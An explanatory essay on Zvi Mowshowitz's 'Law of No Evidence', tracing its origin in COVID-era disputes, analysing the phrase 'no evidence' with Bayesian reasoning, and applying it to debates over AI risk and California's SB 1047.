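# Zvi Mowshowitz's Law of No Evidence and its use in debates about AI risk

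## What is the Law of No Evidence, and where did it come from?

The Law of No Evidence is a rule of thumb about the phrase "no evidence". Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, proposed it in one of his weekly newsletters on COVID-19. He now writes mostly about artificial intelligence and applies the rule there too.

The Law of No Evidence is "Any claim that there is 'no evidence' of something is evidence of bullshit." Mowshowitz first stated it on 13 May 2021 in his newsletter "Covid 5/13: Moving On". *Zvi's Law of No Evidence*, a post by another writer, soon quoted it under his name, and Mowshowitz published his own reference post, "Law of No Evidence", in December 2021. Philosophers use "bullshit" to mean speech intended to affect the listener without regard to whether it is true.

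The law is about people who use the phrase "no evidence", not situations where evidence really is missing. One reader suggested renaming it the Law of "No Evidence", with the quotation marks, to make this clear. Mowshowitz originally argued that if there were truly nothing to be said for a claim, nobody would need to say so. In his view, people use the phrase when some evidence exists and they want to rule it out as the wrong kind. He equated the phrase with a "government denial".

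### The vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after doctors reported a rare clotting disorder in a few recipients, mostly women under 50. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later. Commentators disagreed from the first day about whether the pause would put people off vaccination. The forecaster Nate Silver, quoted at the time in the journalism review CJR, observed that public health people were fairly agnostic, while people who covered politics and the media expected clear harm.

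Surveys then showed no jump in hesitancy. The COVID States Project, a consortium of university researchers who polled Americans throughout the pandemic, wrote in its May 2021 *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause*, "We find no evidence that the pause affected vaccine intentions." This is probably the survey Mowshowitz was looking at, though other pollsters reported similar results. *Vaccine Hesitancy and the J&J Vaccine Suspension* (2021), from Delphi, a Carnegie Mellon University research group that was surveying nearly 40,000 people a day, reported no major change by 23 April.

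The consortium had decent grounds for its conclusion. Its researchers compared different people before and after the pause, and also questioned 1,143 unvaccinated people a second time, according to Northwestern's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021). Northeastern's *After the Johnson & Johnson pause, enthusiasm for COVID-19 vaccines remains steady* reports that the share of people eager to get a vaccine "as soon as possible" rose from 31 to 36 percent across the pause. The same researchers had described their findings much better a month before they wrote "no evidence". They judged it "very unlikely" in the COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* that the pause had had major negative effects on attitudes, which made clear how confident they were and what size of effect they meant.

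Mowshowitz countered the survey with the number of doses given. The rate of first doses in the US rose from late December until about the middle of April, then dropped. Reason's *COVID-19 Vaccination Rates Plummet Since Johnson & Johnson Vaccine Pause* quoted the writer Daniel Bier, who put the fall at over 40 percent. Mowshowitz conceded that first doses had peaked slightly before the pause, but he thought nobody could look at the chart and believe that the week after it continued the earlier trend. He had also seen people he knew voice new doubts, and questions about the pause took up a good part of every vaccine FAQ he was helping to draft.

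The consortium's researchers had another explanation for the drop, that the country was running out of people who wanted the vaccine. Mowshowitz argued that, if so, doses should have kept falling. But the decline had stalled by the second week of May, before 12- to 15-year-olds had begun getting their shots, which looks more like a scare wearing off. He called this only suggestive.

He called the survey "an important challenge" to his view and admitted that the result surprised him. He then tried to reconcile it with the dose counts. The survey sorted people into broad groups, so someone could become less keen without changing group. Or people might tell a pollster that they still wanted the vaccine, but decide to wait until the matter was sorted out, and then keep waiting. Neither explanation quite satisfied him, because the people around him were openly hesitant and a survey should have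 picked that up. He didn't settle whether the survey was flawed or he had misunderstood something.

### Did the pause raise hesitancy?

Judging by later work, it mostly did not. The day after the newsletter, Jacobson (2021) reviewed the available polls for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence*. He rated a White House official's claim that confidence in the vaccines rose after the pause "Half True". The polls he gathered conflict, depending on what the pollsters asked.

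| Share of respondents who | Before the pause | After it began |
|---|---|---|
| would refuse a vaccine or were unsure (YouGov) | 40% | 32% |
| thought the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe (YouGov) | 52% | 37% |
| named Johnson & Johnson as their first choice (Dynata) | 29% | 17% |
| feared serious side effects, among people not yet convinced they should get vaccinated right away (Kaiser) | 70% | 81% |
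| feared the same, among women in that group (Kaiser) | 77% | 92% |

Trust in one brand fell sharply, and worry rose among people who were already wavering, even as the overall share of refusers and doubters went down.

*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed later study. It used online surveys with 56,193 unvaccinated respondents from 30 March to 13 May 2021 to track the daily share who were hesitant or opposed. That share was rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. If the pause had frightened large numbers of people, the share should have risen faster, but its rise slowed.

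The flattening at the start of the pause was not statistically significant. A result is statistically significant when the probability of getting one at least that large, if there were no real effect, falls below a threshold set in advance, usually 5 percent. Here the probability was about 10 percent, so a change at least that large would occur roughly one time in ten if the pause had done nothing to the trend. A result that misses the threshold does not show that there was no effect, because the data may be too noisy to tell. Much of the trouble with "no evidence" comes from people who forget this.

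Some of this study's details are more favorable to Mowshowitz. Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy had been falling, rose during the pause, and then levelled off. Those who said the pause had made them less willing to get vaccinated had become less willing to take any COVID-19 vaccine, including the other brands. The measure is also hard to interpret, because willing people leave the unvaccinated pool when they get a shot, which raises the hesitant share of those who remain. A slower rise in hesitancy could therefore mean that attitudes were holding steady or that fewer willing people were getting vaccinated. The second possibility is close to what Mowshowitz suspected. Salmon and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination.

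This makes the founding case awkward for the law. The dose counts and the Kaiser poll were some evidence that the pause did harm, so the phrase was wrong as worded. But the general rise in hesitancy that the researchers were denying does not seem to have happened, though surveys of attitudes can't establish why the doses fell. Mowshowitz became more certain over time. He was puzzled in May, but in December 2021 he described the denial as "over-the-top levels of obvious nonsense".

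### Omicron

Omicron, a new and fast-spreading variant of the virus, prompted the December post. Doctors in South Africa were reporting that it seemed milder than Delta, the variant before it. Mowshowitz complained that one assessment after another declared "no evidence" of lower severity, often because a single data point had not shown it. People then turned this into a claim that Omicron was definitely no milder, and scolded anyone who speculated otherwise.

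Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published an essay against the phrase "no evidence" the day before the *Financial Times* ran an article that used it about Omicron. In his *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*, Alexander explained that the wording was based on one study of a complicated question, which had failed to reject the null hypothesis, the starting assumption that there is no difference to find. One of his readers noticed that the article itself mentioned the reports from South African medics. Those reports were weak evidence, but the journalists had printed them under a claim that there was none.

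Alexander compared the article with forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probabilities of events. Before the study came out, forecasters collectively put the chance that Omicron was less lethal than Delta at 72 percent. They lowered it to 63 percent in response to the study, but soon raised it again, and it was at 80 percent when Alexander wrote. They had treated the study as modest evidence against Omicron being milder and kept weighing it with everything else they knew. A reader who saw only the "no evidence" line could easily have concluded that the question was settled.

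Later research found that people who caught Omicron were less likely to need hospital care or to die than people who caught Delta, as the forecasters had thought likely. One correct forecast can't show that 80 percent was the right estimate, but Omicron is a much clearer example of what the phrase leaves out than the vaccine pause is.

### Two senses of "evidence"

Both disputes depend on which of two meanings the word "evidence" is given. Downey, in *Absence of Evidence*, gives the probabilistic sense, which probability theorists use: an observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it would be more likely if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. The evidence doesn't have to be strong. A doctor's impression, a dip in a chart or a neighbour's remark counts if it is even slightly more likely in one case than in the other.

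In the formal sense, only material that meets an accepted standard counts as evidence. In medicine, that standard is often a published randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to a treatment or a comparison group. For any claim that people seriously argue about, "there is no evidence" is often true in the formal sense but nearly always false in the probabilistic sense.

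Mowshowitz thinks that speakers exploit the gap through a motte and bailey. The term, taken from a type of medieval castle, means asserting a strong claim and, when challenged, retreating to a weak one that is easy to defend. With "no evidence", the strong claim is that something is false, and the weak claim is that nobody has proved it in a peer-reviewed randomised trial with a statistically significant result. Suppose an official announces that there is no evidence Omicron is milder, and the public concludes that it isn't. When a critic brings up the South African reports, the official truthfully answers that no study has established the point, and the public goes on believing that Omicron isn't milder.

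The weak claim is easy to defend because it is true of many ideas, both sensible and absurd. Alexander observed that writers could say there was "no evidence" that vaccine complications had killed 45,000 people, or that parachutes save people who fall out of planes. Mowshowitz raised the first figure to 450,000 and remarked that there was even more no evidence for that.

He also compared the phrase to the rules of a criminal court. A court may exclude facts that everyone in the room knows to be true if the police obtained them improperly, and it presumes the defendant innocent until the admitted facts prove guilt. Mowshowitz approves of these rules when the state wants to imprison someone, since it is better to let ten guilty people go than to imprison one innocent person. He objects to using the same procedure to find out what is going on in the world. An acquittal doesn't change what other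 people know. A detective often knows who committed a crime long before there is enough evidence for an arrest, and should act on that knowledge.

He also complained that people with influence decide who has the burden of proof in public debate, whereas in court this is settled in advance. He argued that they demand proof to the courtroom standard for statements they dislike, but let statements they like stand until somebody disproves them.

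The comparison is a little unfair to lawyers. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten pointed out that in law any fact is evidence if it makes a conclusion somewhat more likely, which is more or less Downey's definition. Courts are strict about which evidence a jury may hear and how much a conviction requires. A prosecutor who loses has failed to prove the case, but nobody would ordinarily say there was no evidence.

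### Milder versions of the complaint

Other people had noticed the ambiguity years earlier. In 2008 the blog Overcoming Bias published *Doctor, There are Two Kinds of "No Evidence"*, which Econlib (2008) attributes to David Balan. Balan had gone with a relative to see an eminent cancer specialist. The relative's scans were clear, and the question was how much longer to continue chemotherapy. The specialist said there was "no evidence" that more chemotherapy did any good after that point, so it should stop. Balan asked whether many studies had looked for a benefit and failed to find one, or whether hardly anyone had looked. The argument for stopping would be overwhelming in the first case, but in the second, doctor and patient would have to rely on theory, experience and judgment. As far as Balan could tell, the specialist did not see the difference.

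Balan did suggest, charitably, that the doctor might have understood this but concluded that physicians who act on imperfect evidence end up treating too much, and so adopted a rule of doing nothing without strong evidence. That rule would be defensible, but the patient would have heard a policy about when to act as a fact about chemotherapy.

Doctors have made the same criticism. *EBM's Six Dangerous Words*, a commentary on evidence-based medicine, objects that "there is no evidence to suggest" is "ambiguous while seeming precise". The phrase can mean that researchers have shown a treatment to be useless or that the question is still open, and the two call for different clinical decisions.

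Alexander applied the complaint to journalism in his December 2021 essay, "The Phrase 'No Evidence' Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication". In a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty Is as Hard as Breaking Any* (2021), he says that science writers use "no evidence" for two opposite situations: when a claim is very plausible but nobody has checked it yet, and when there is solid evidence that it is false and people should stop repeating it. He calls the effect on trust in science journalism "utterly corrosive".

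He thought neither stricter nor looser standards would fix the problem. People rightly accept informal evidence that parachutes work, without a trial. They rightly remain unconvinced by hundreds of eyewitnesses to alien abduction, and they rightly discount even published journal articles that favour homeopathy. In each case, they weigh the new information against everything else they know. He advised headline writers to say there is no evidence either way if nobody has looked into whether snake oil works. If scientists think it doesn't work, he suggested "Scientists: Snake Oil Doesn't Work", which at least shows whose opinion it is. He thought the phrase persists because scientists and journalists are "fundamentally confused" about what evidence is.

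Mowshowitz recommended the essay warmly but said that Alexander was "being too kind". He agreed that saying "no evidence" was lazy and made for bad reporting, but he mainly objected to it as "a magic phrase used to intentionally manipulate understanding". He argued that it lets a speaker sound scientific while making people who learn from ordinary observation look irresponsible. Several of his own readers doubted that most people who use the phrase act in bad faith. Mowshowitz allowed very little room for innocent error. He wrote that anyone who says "no evidence" when they mean "false" is knowingly saying what is not so, and he wanted people to treat them accordingly.

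## What can be inferred when someone says there is "no evidence"?

Suppose a health official announces that there is "no evidence" that a drug causes a certain side effect. A listener can infer something about the drug, because researchers may have looked for the side effect and failed to find it. How much the listener can infer depends on how good the search was. The listener can also infer something about the official from the choice of phrase, based on who tends to use it, and Mowshowitz's law concerns only this second inference.

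### What a failed search shows

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI risk and founded the discussion forum LessWrong, explained how to learn from failed searches in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. His example is the testimony of Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, at a congressional hearing about Japanese Americans in February 1942. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign" because it suggested that a fifth column, a hidden network of saboteurs, was waiting to act. Yudkowsky replies that a fifth column might well hold back, but a lack of sabotage is even more likely if no fifth column exists. The lack of sabotage therefore made a fifth column less likely, without ruling one out.

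Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after an observation, gives the size of the change. If H is the hypothesis that the side effect is real, and the vertical bar means "given", then:

P(H | nothing found) = P(H) × P(nothing found | H) ÷ P(nothing found)

Suppose, for illustration, that the side effect has a 30 percent chance of being real before anyone looks. Researchers then run a large trial that would detect a real side effect 80 percent of the time and would never report one that isn't there, and they find nothing. Out of 1,000 drugs like this one, 300 would have the side effect, and the trial would miss it in 60 of them. It would also find nothing for the 700 drugs without it. So 60 of the 760 drugs with a clean result would have the side effect, and the probability has fallen from 30 percent to about 8 percent.

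A small trial that would detect the side effect only 5 percent of the time would miss 285 of the 300 harmful drugs. About 29 percent of the 985 drugs with a clean result would therefore be harmful, so the researchers would have learned almost nothing. Yet both teams could announce "no evidence" of a side effect, and the listener could not tell which trial had taken place.

On 14 January 2020 the World Health Organization tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" that the new coronavirus passed from person to person. The investigation was preliminary and the disease had become known only two weeks earlier, so the investigators were likely to find no clear evidence whether or not the virus was spreading that way. On 20 January Chinese officials confirmed that it was. *Heuristic*, a LessWrong post about the phrase "no evidence", cites the tweet as an early example of what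 health authorities got wrong.

The searcher also has to know how good the search is. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) gives the example of a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with an overpowering smell. The shopper smells nothing and suspects that the shop has none, but then wonders whether their nose is working, so they sniff a mandarin. Being able to smell it isn't evidence about the shop's stock, but it shows that their nose works, so they can be much more confident that there are no durians.

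Even when nobody has looked for something, a lack of sightings can be weak evidence that it doesn't exist. A commenter on *Zvi’s Law of No Evidence* observed that people might have run into Bigfoot, the giant ape of North American folklore, by accident if it existed.

That post quotes Mowshowitz's law next to Yudkowsky's statement that "in probability theory, absence of evidence is always evidence of absence". The two are compatible, because Yudkowsky was writing about the search and Mowshowitz about the person who describes it. It may seem odd to distrust someone for reporting a fact that does count against the hypothesis. But a person who has searched well can say "we have evidence against this" and explain what they did, so the law is a reason to wonder why someone chose the vaguer phrase "no evidence".

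### What the phrase shows about the speaker

Bayes' rule also applies to speakers, though the figures here are again illustrative and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 20 percent of the people who comment on some controversy are bullshitting, and that 60 percent of the bullshitters would say "no evidence", compared with 20 percent of everyone else. Out of 1,000 commentators, 120 bullshitters and 160 others would use the phrase. Someone who uses it therefore has about a 43 percent chance (120 in 280) of being a bullshitter, up from 20 percent.

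That large increase is enough to support the law, because Mowshowitz called the phrase evidence of bullshit, not proof. On these figures, though, most people who say "no evidence" are not bullshitting. The result also depends heavily on the guess that bullshitters use the phrase three times as often as other people. If half of the other people used it, the chance would rise only from 20 to 23 percent. If everyone used it equally often, the chance wouldn't rise at all.

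None of this shows that the side effect is real. Bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true, so their words carry little information in either direction, whereas listeners could learn the truth from someone who always lied by reversing whatever the liar said. A listener who thought the side effect 30 percent likely should still think it about 30 percent likely after deciding that the official is bullshitting. The easiest way to misuse the law is to conclude that something must be true because someone is bullshitting about it.

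### Would anyone deny evidence that doesn't exist?

Mowshowitz argues in *Covid 5/13: Moving On* that nobody would need to deny evidence that didn't exist, which is an argument about motive. A commenter on *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* added that the denial shows that the speaker believes listeners find the claim plausible and wants to change that.

A rumour is enough to create a need to say there is "no evidence", and people assert plenty of things for no good reason. One commenter used the example of Bigfoot. If people insist that Bigfoot exists but have no evidence, others must be able to say so. In this commenter's view, a vague outline in a snowstorm "really truly isn't evidence for Bigfoot", and if every assertion counted as evidence for itself, people would have an incentive to assert more.

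The reply was that an assertion is no evidence only if people would make it equally often whether or not it was true. Someone who saw a real Bigfoot would presumably mention it, so reported sightings are evidence, though weak. This is correct but matters very little. Suppose such reports were certain to appear if Bigfoot existed and 99 percent likely to appear if it didn't. Someone who had put the chance of Bigfoot at one in a million should then raise it to about 1.01 in a million. "There is no evidence of Bigfoot" is false in the probabilistic sense, but it would hardly mislead a listener who took it at face value.

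To avoid this problem, another participant suggested saying that, as far as the speaker knows, nobody has presented evidence that a reasonable person would find compelling. No one could fairly call this wording bullshit, though it is long.

The Bigfoot case is a counterexample to Mowshowitz's argument as he stated it, but a weaker version still holds. When someone says there is "no evidence" for a claim, somebody has usually been arguing for that claim. *Epistemologies of evidence-based medicine* (Buts, Baker and colleagues, 2021) gives examples that fit this, taken from a 5.6-million-word collection of online articles and blog posts. The word "evidence" appears 4,402 times in the collection, 229 of them directly after "no". Two bloggers, writing eight years apart, both wrote "there is no evidence of a link between", one to reject a link between vaccines and autism and the other to reject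 a link between the weedkiller glyphosate and several disorders.

The two bloggers were not in equally strong positions. Researchers have tested the vaccine claim many times, whereas Buts and colleagues described the studies of glyphosate as inconclusive. They found that the glyphosate dispute had become a stalemate, with each side leaving it to the other to prove its case. Critics argued that the chemical was unsafe because nobody had proved it safe, and defenders argued that it was safe because nobody had proved it harmful. It makes sense to ask what the other side's argument was, but there may not be much of one.

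### Manipulation, confusion or caution?

The readers who doubted Mowshowitz's charge of bad faith, some of whom dislike the phrase as much as he does, had duller explanations.

The most obvious inference is that the speaker is confused. *“No evidence” as a Valley of Bad Rationality* compares the cancer specialist in Balan's story with an ordinary football fan. The fan has never heard of a significance test, but knows that another four-touchdown game makes a quarterback somewhat more likely to be named the season's best player. The doctor learned in an introductory course that a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't count, so he reasons worse than the fan. A further course would have taught him what to do when the data are inconclusive.

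*What we've got here is a failure to communicate scientific evidence* (Sotala, 2013) describes an honest misunderstanding. An excited layperson tells a scientist about a new way to lose weight or raise children. The scientist answers that there is no scientific evidence for it, meaning that the method might work but the successes could be coincidence, and the layperson takes the answer to mean something else.

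Trained researchers make a similar mistake in print. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (2025) examined articles from ten psychology journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. It estimated that about 81 percent of the articles that discussed a statistically nonsignificant result may have misread it as showing no effect. The figure for 2021 was 78 percent. The psychologists were writing for colleagues who could check their statistics, so most of them probably weren't trying to fool anyone. The study measured the mistake behind the phrase "no evidence", not uses of the phrase itself.

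Other readers suggested that people use the phrase because they fear blame. An official who says "there is no evidence of harm" instead of "I think this is probably safe" avoids making a judgment that could prove wrong and be held against them. BMJ's *Beware evidence-based evangelists* (2013) makes a similar complaint about politicians, who in the blogger's impression "cover themselves" with this sort of jargon when they want to avoid adopting a policy. Still other readers thought the motive was status. One who knew many doctors and health administrators thought they were often as lost as everybody else and used phrases like this to sound authoritative to one another.

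Only some of these explanations count against the law. Someone who says "no evidence" to avoid blame or to sound important is bullshitting in the philosophers' sense, and the law describes them well. But they may not be trying to control what anyone thinks, which is a problem for Mowshowitz's charge of manipulation. Confused speakers do count against the law, because they are trying to tell the truth and failing. The more of them there are, the closer the realistic figure gets to 23 percent rather than 43. The psychology results suggest there are many, so Mowshowitz's claim that "no evidence" is never an honest mistake is very hard to maintain.

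A reader who later reviewed the law on LessWrong valued it as a weapon against people and institutions that lie and mislead. The reviewer had used it several times, mostly to answer tweets, but did not want it used among friends or on LessWrong, where people are supposed to be looking for the truth together.

The arithmetic supports this restriction. If only 2 percent of a person's friends are bullshitting at any time, and the other illustrative figures stay the same, hearing the phrase from a friend raises the chance that the friend is bullshitting to about 6 percent, so treating that friend as a manipulator would nearly always be a mistake. If 60 percent of the speakers in a political fight are bullshitting, the phrase raises the chance to about 82 percent, but the law adds little for a listener who already knows that most of the speakers are bullshitting.

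### Other objections

The law's phrase "any claim" is too broad. When a radiologist writes that an X-ray shows no evidence of a fracture, the phrase describes a particular search by a method whose reliability other doctors know. Honest radiologists write it constantly, so readers can't infer anything about a radiologist from it. A defender can reasonably answer that the law is a rule of thumb that holds in general despite exceptions, but that means giving up the word "any". How much can be inferred from the phrase depends on who is speaking and how such people normally talk.

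The Bigfoot commenter also objected to judging arguments by their form. Claiming that the form of an argument proves bad faith, as we may be tempted to do when people we dislike say things that are clearly wrong, shifts the discussion from whether they are right to what their motives are. The commenter thought both discussions were necessary but should be kept separate.

Most listeners can't check most claims, so they have to decide whom to trust, and the speaker's choice of words is one of the few things they can observe. Once a listener has read the studies, however, the wording hardly matters, because a badly worded summary doesn't make a good trial any weaker.

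A more technical objection relies on a principle that Yudkowsky set out in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Before making an observation, a person's average expected belief afterwards must equal their belief now. In symbols, with E standing for the observation:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The large drug trial obeys this rule. It had a 24 percent chance of finding the side effect, which would have raised the probability that the side effect existed to 100 percent, and a 76 percent chance of finding nothing, which would have lowered it to about 8 percent. The weighted average is 30 percent, the same as the starting probability. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that people can still predict which way their belief will probably move. The researchers could expect to become less worried, as long as a smaller chance of becoming much more worried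 balanced this out.

The rule does forbid counting an observation and its opposite as support for the same thing. Yudkowsky's example is from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. A wicked life was taken as proof that the accused was guilty, and so was a good life, because witches were thought to try to seem virtuous.

A careless user of the law could treat officials the same way, concluding that the drug is harmful if they admit to evidence of harm and that they are hiding the evidence if they say there is none. The law doesn't require this, because it is about the speaker. But its users have to accept that if saying "no evidence" raises the chance of bullshit from 20 to 43 percent, avoiding the phrase must lower it, in this case to about 11 percent. Anyone who would have distrusted the official either way has learned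 nothing from the phrase.

Someone can count both an admission and a denial as signs of harm without breaking the rule, because officials can also say nothing. If officials mostly stay silent when nothing is wrong, any statement is a little worrying. This is close to Mowshowitz's argument that nobody denies evidence that doesn't exist. But someone who reasons this way must then find silence reassuring, which a person who suspects a cover-up is unlikely to do.

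### What to say instead

The most useful alternative to "there is no evidence" is to name the missing observation and say how hard anyone looked for it. "Our trial of 20,000 people would probably have detected this side effect, and it didn't" is longer, but the listener can draw a conclusion from it. One epidemiologist revised his statements in this way in 2021 after people on Twitter objected to the phrase. He wrote that nobody had yet found US cases that genetically matched certain new variants of the coronavirus, and explained why the variants might be in the country anyway.

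Doctors often need to give advice as well as report results. In *EBM’s Six Dangerous Words*, the physician Scott Braithwaite reported that "there is no evidence to suggest" appeared 3,055 times in MEDLINE, a database of medical research. He wanted colleagues to choose between four replacements:

- the evidence is inconclusive, and we don't know what is best;
- the evidence is inconclusive, but my experience or other knowledge suggests a particular course;
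- researchers have proved that this has no benefit;
- this is a close call, and the risks exceed the benefits for some patients but not for others.

Braithwaite accepted that doing nothing for lack of evidence can be sensible when a treatment is risky or expensive. It makes less sense when the treatment is cheap and harmless and experience suggests that it helps.

Alexander suggested using "no evidence either way" in headlines, which at least stops readers from mistaking an open question for a settled one. One LessWrong reader thought the phrase still blurred the difference between looking without success and not looking. For example, if your partner asks whether there is any milk and you haven't opened the fridge, you say that you haven't checked.

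*Heuristic* suggests that listeners replace "no evidence" with "no reason" and see whether the sentence still sounds true. "There is no evidence to suggest that holding on to the tail of a plane during take-off is dangerous" might sound true, since presumably nobody has run the study, but it would be absurd to say there is "no reason" to suggest this. If the new sentence is obviously false, the original was probably misleading. If both seem equally true, the original is fine. Most cases fall in between, and then the claim is probably weaker than it sounds but may still have some merit.

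The test's main attraction is that it needs no mathematics, but its reliability depends on the listener's background knowledge. One commenter pointed out that "there is no reason to suggest that vaccines cause autism" doesn't sound obviously true or false to someone who hasn't seen the research. Another joked that there was no evidence the substitution improved outcomes.

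## How is the law used against people who dismiss AI risk?

In *AI #49*, an early February 2024 issue of his weekly AI newsletter, Mowshowitz discussed two new studies of whether chatbots could help people plan biological attacks. He didn't cite the Law of No Evidence there, but he made much the same complaint about one of them.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* compared people who could use GPT-4 with people who had only the internet. The GPT-4 users did slightly better, but the paper reported that the gains "were not large enough to be statistically significant". Mowshowitz called this a "Bad Use of Statistical Significance Testing". He argued that the experts in the study had improved across the board, and that researchers whose sample is too small to confirm such a gain should run a bigger study. He suggested 100 participants, each paired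 with an OpenAI employee to help them use the model well.

Mowshowitz was right that a gain can miss the threshold for statistical significance and still be weak evidence. But he went too far in writing that the experts' improvement was "quite obviously not a coincidence", because the test had not ruled out coincidence. OpenAI had not said there was "no evidence". It published the size of the gains, which let Mowshowitz draw his own conclusion, and called for more research.

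The other study, by the research organisation RAND, found that chatbots were no better than Google for planning an attack. Mowshowitz wanted to encourage people to publish negative results like this one. He thought GPT-4's help was harmless for the time being, but he was worried about later models.

In the same issue he counted weak evidence against his own side. People have often wrongly predicted disaster from a new technology, and he asked how much this should count against the fear that AI smarter than humans might kill everyone. He answered "a substantial amount", and said it would be decisive if we knew nothing else. Anyone who objects to the phrase "no evidence" has to count such evidence too, because evidence in the probabilistic sense includes observations they would rather ignore.

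One dissatisfied reader wrote that careful thinkers, religions and opponents of technology all produce convincing arguments, and that at least two of these groups are "just emitting evidence free bullshit". The reader wanted measurements, and asked what the AI equivalent would be of the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb.

### Evidence of a catastrophe that hasn't happened

Mowshowitz didn't answer that question in the newsletter, but the usual argument against dismissing AI risk for lack of evidence has four steps:

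1. Someone says there is no evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning that no accepted study or recorded incident shows it.
2. Nobody can observe a catastrophe before it happens, and if it kills everyone, nobody will be left to record it.
3. The speaker would therefore say "no evidence" whether the danger was real or not.
4. A statement that people would make in either case tells a listener nothing about the danger.

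SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* makes a related argument about biological weapons without using Mowshowitz's law. A science blog post, *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, summarises the hierarchy. Reasoning from first principles is at the bottom and persuades no sceptics. Tests of AI models are the next level up, followed by experiments on how much the models help people with real tasks. An actual incident is at the top, so someone who accepts only that level of evidence can't be persuaded until people have been hurt.

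The second step is too strong. Large disasters often follow smaller accidents, and researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities and habits. If careful tests kept finding none, that would be evidence of safety. People who worry about AI should therefore be able to say what they expect to see before a catastrophe. If they say that dangerous behaviour will appear only in much more capable systems, they may be right, but then the behaviour of today's models can't count for or against their view. If they treat good behaviour as a sign that an AI is hiding something, they risk repeating Earl Warren's mistake of treating the absence of sabotage as a sign of a plot.

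Some people dismiss AI risk because they think nobody can know anything about it. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that no one can foresee the long-run effects of a radical new technology. He said that no one foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that it was still good that people went ahead with fire. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had moved from "no one can predict this" to "it'll be fine", even though we can't predict a good outcome if we can't predict the outcome at all.

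### Who has to prove what?

The argument became practical in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. In August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, but "ample evidence" of harms such as discrimination. They also objected that the bill would hold developers to standardised tests that did not yet exist. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, repeated in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that any framework for AI risk "should be based on empirical data".

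The law doesn't apply to this letter, because "little" implies that there is some evidence and prompts the reader to ask how much. The letter may have been wrong about the bill, but it openly compared two sets of harms.

Casado (2024) made the fullest case for waiting in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He wants governments to focus on marginal risk, meaning a new class of risk that a technology introduces and that existing policy can't handle. The early internet created such a risk when worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, began to spread. Governments had to change their approach because countries that relied more on computers had become more vulnerable.

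Casado points out that decades of law already apply to AI systems, as they do to any other software. New rules can also do harm. He thinks, for example, that attempts to put backdoors into phones and encryption failed and may have weakened security. He would therefore leave the existing rules alone until researchers understand what AI adds to the risks of ordinary computing, which he says is still a matter of "research questions and hypotheticals".

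He also gives examples of warnings that did not come true. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet companies have since run far more powerful models for years with what he calls "minimal effects on the threat landscape". People later feared that deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings, would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but he had not seen "a single meaningful example" of this.

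Casado's firm, a16z, had a stake in the outcome. It had written to Wiener in August that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment (a16z, 2024). The firm's stake is a good reason to check Casado's argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The failed warnings are evidence, and how much they count depends on how likely people said the harm was. Someone who was 90 percent sure that GPT-2 would cause serious harm should lose a lot of credibility, while someone who put the chance at 1 percent should lose hardly any. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten quoted Alexander's imagined critic, who complains that safety advocates panicked about models trained with 10^23 calculations, then 10^24, and are now panicking about 10^25. The commenter took Alexander to mean that the earlier mistakes shouldn't be used to reject the new warning. Mowshowitz's position seems better because he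 counts the mistakes as evidence and then considers what else is known.

Casado's essay is weakest where he says that nobody yet understands the marginal risks but also that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", citing self-driving cars and systems that diagnose illness. The safety of a self-driving car is very little evidence about whether a different model could help someone make a weapon. His argument is close to the motte and bailey that Mowshowitz described. Readers may conclude that AI is safe, when the defensible claim is that researchers haven't finished studying it.

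Waiting for evidence before regulating can also delay that evidence. In 2024 technology lobbyists were trying to overturn a US requirement that developers report very large training runs, and Mowshowitz accused them in *AI #49* of not wanting the government to know which models companies were training. Governments use reporting rules partly to find out whether there is a problem, so it makes little sense to demand proof of the problem first. Casado's test would be much more reasonable if he exempted rules of this kind, which burden developers less than restrictions do and produce the research he asks for.

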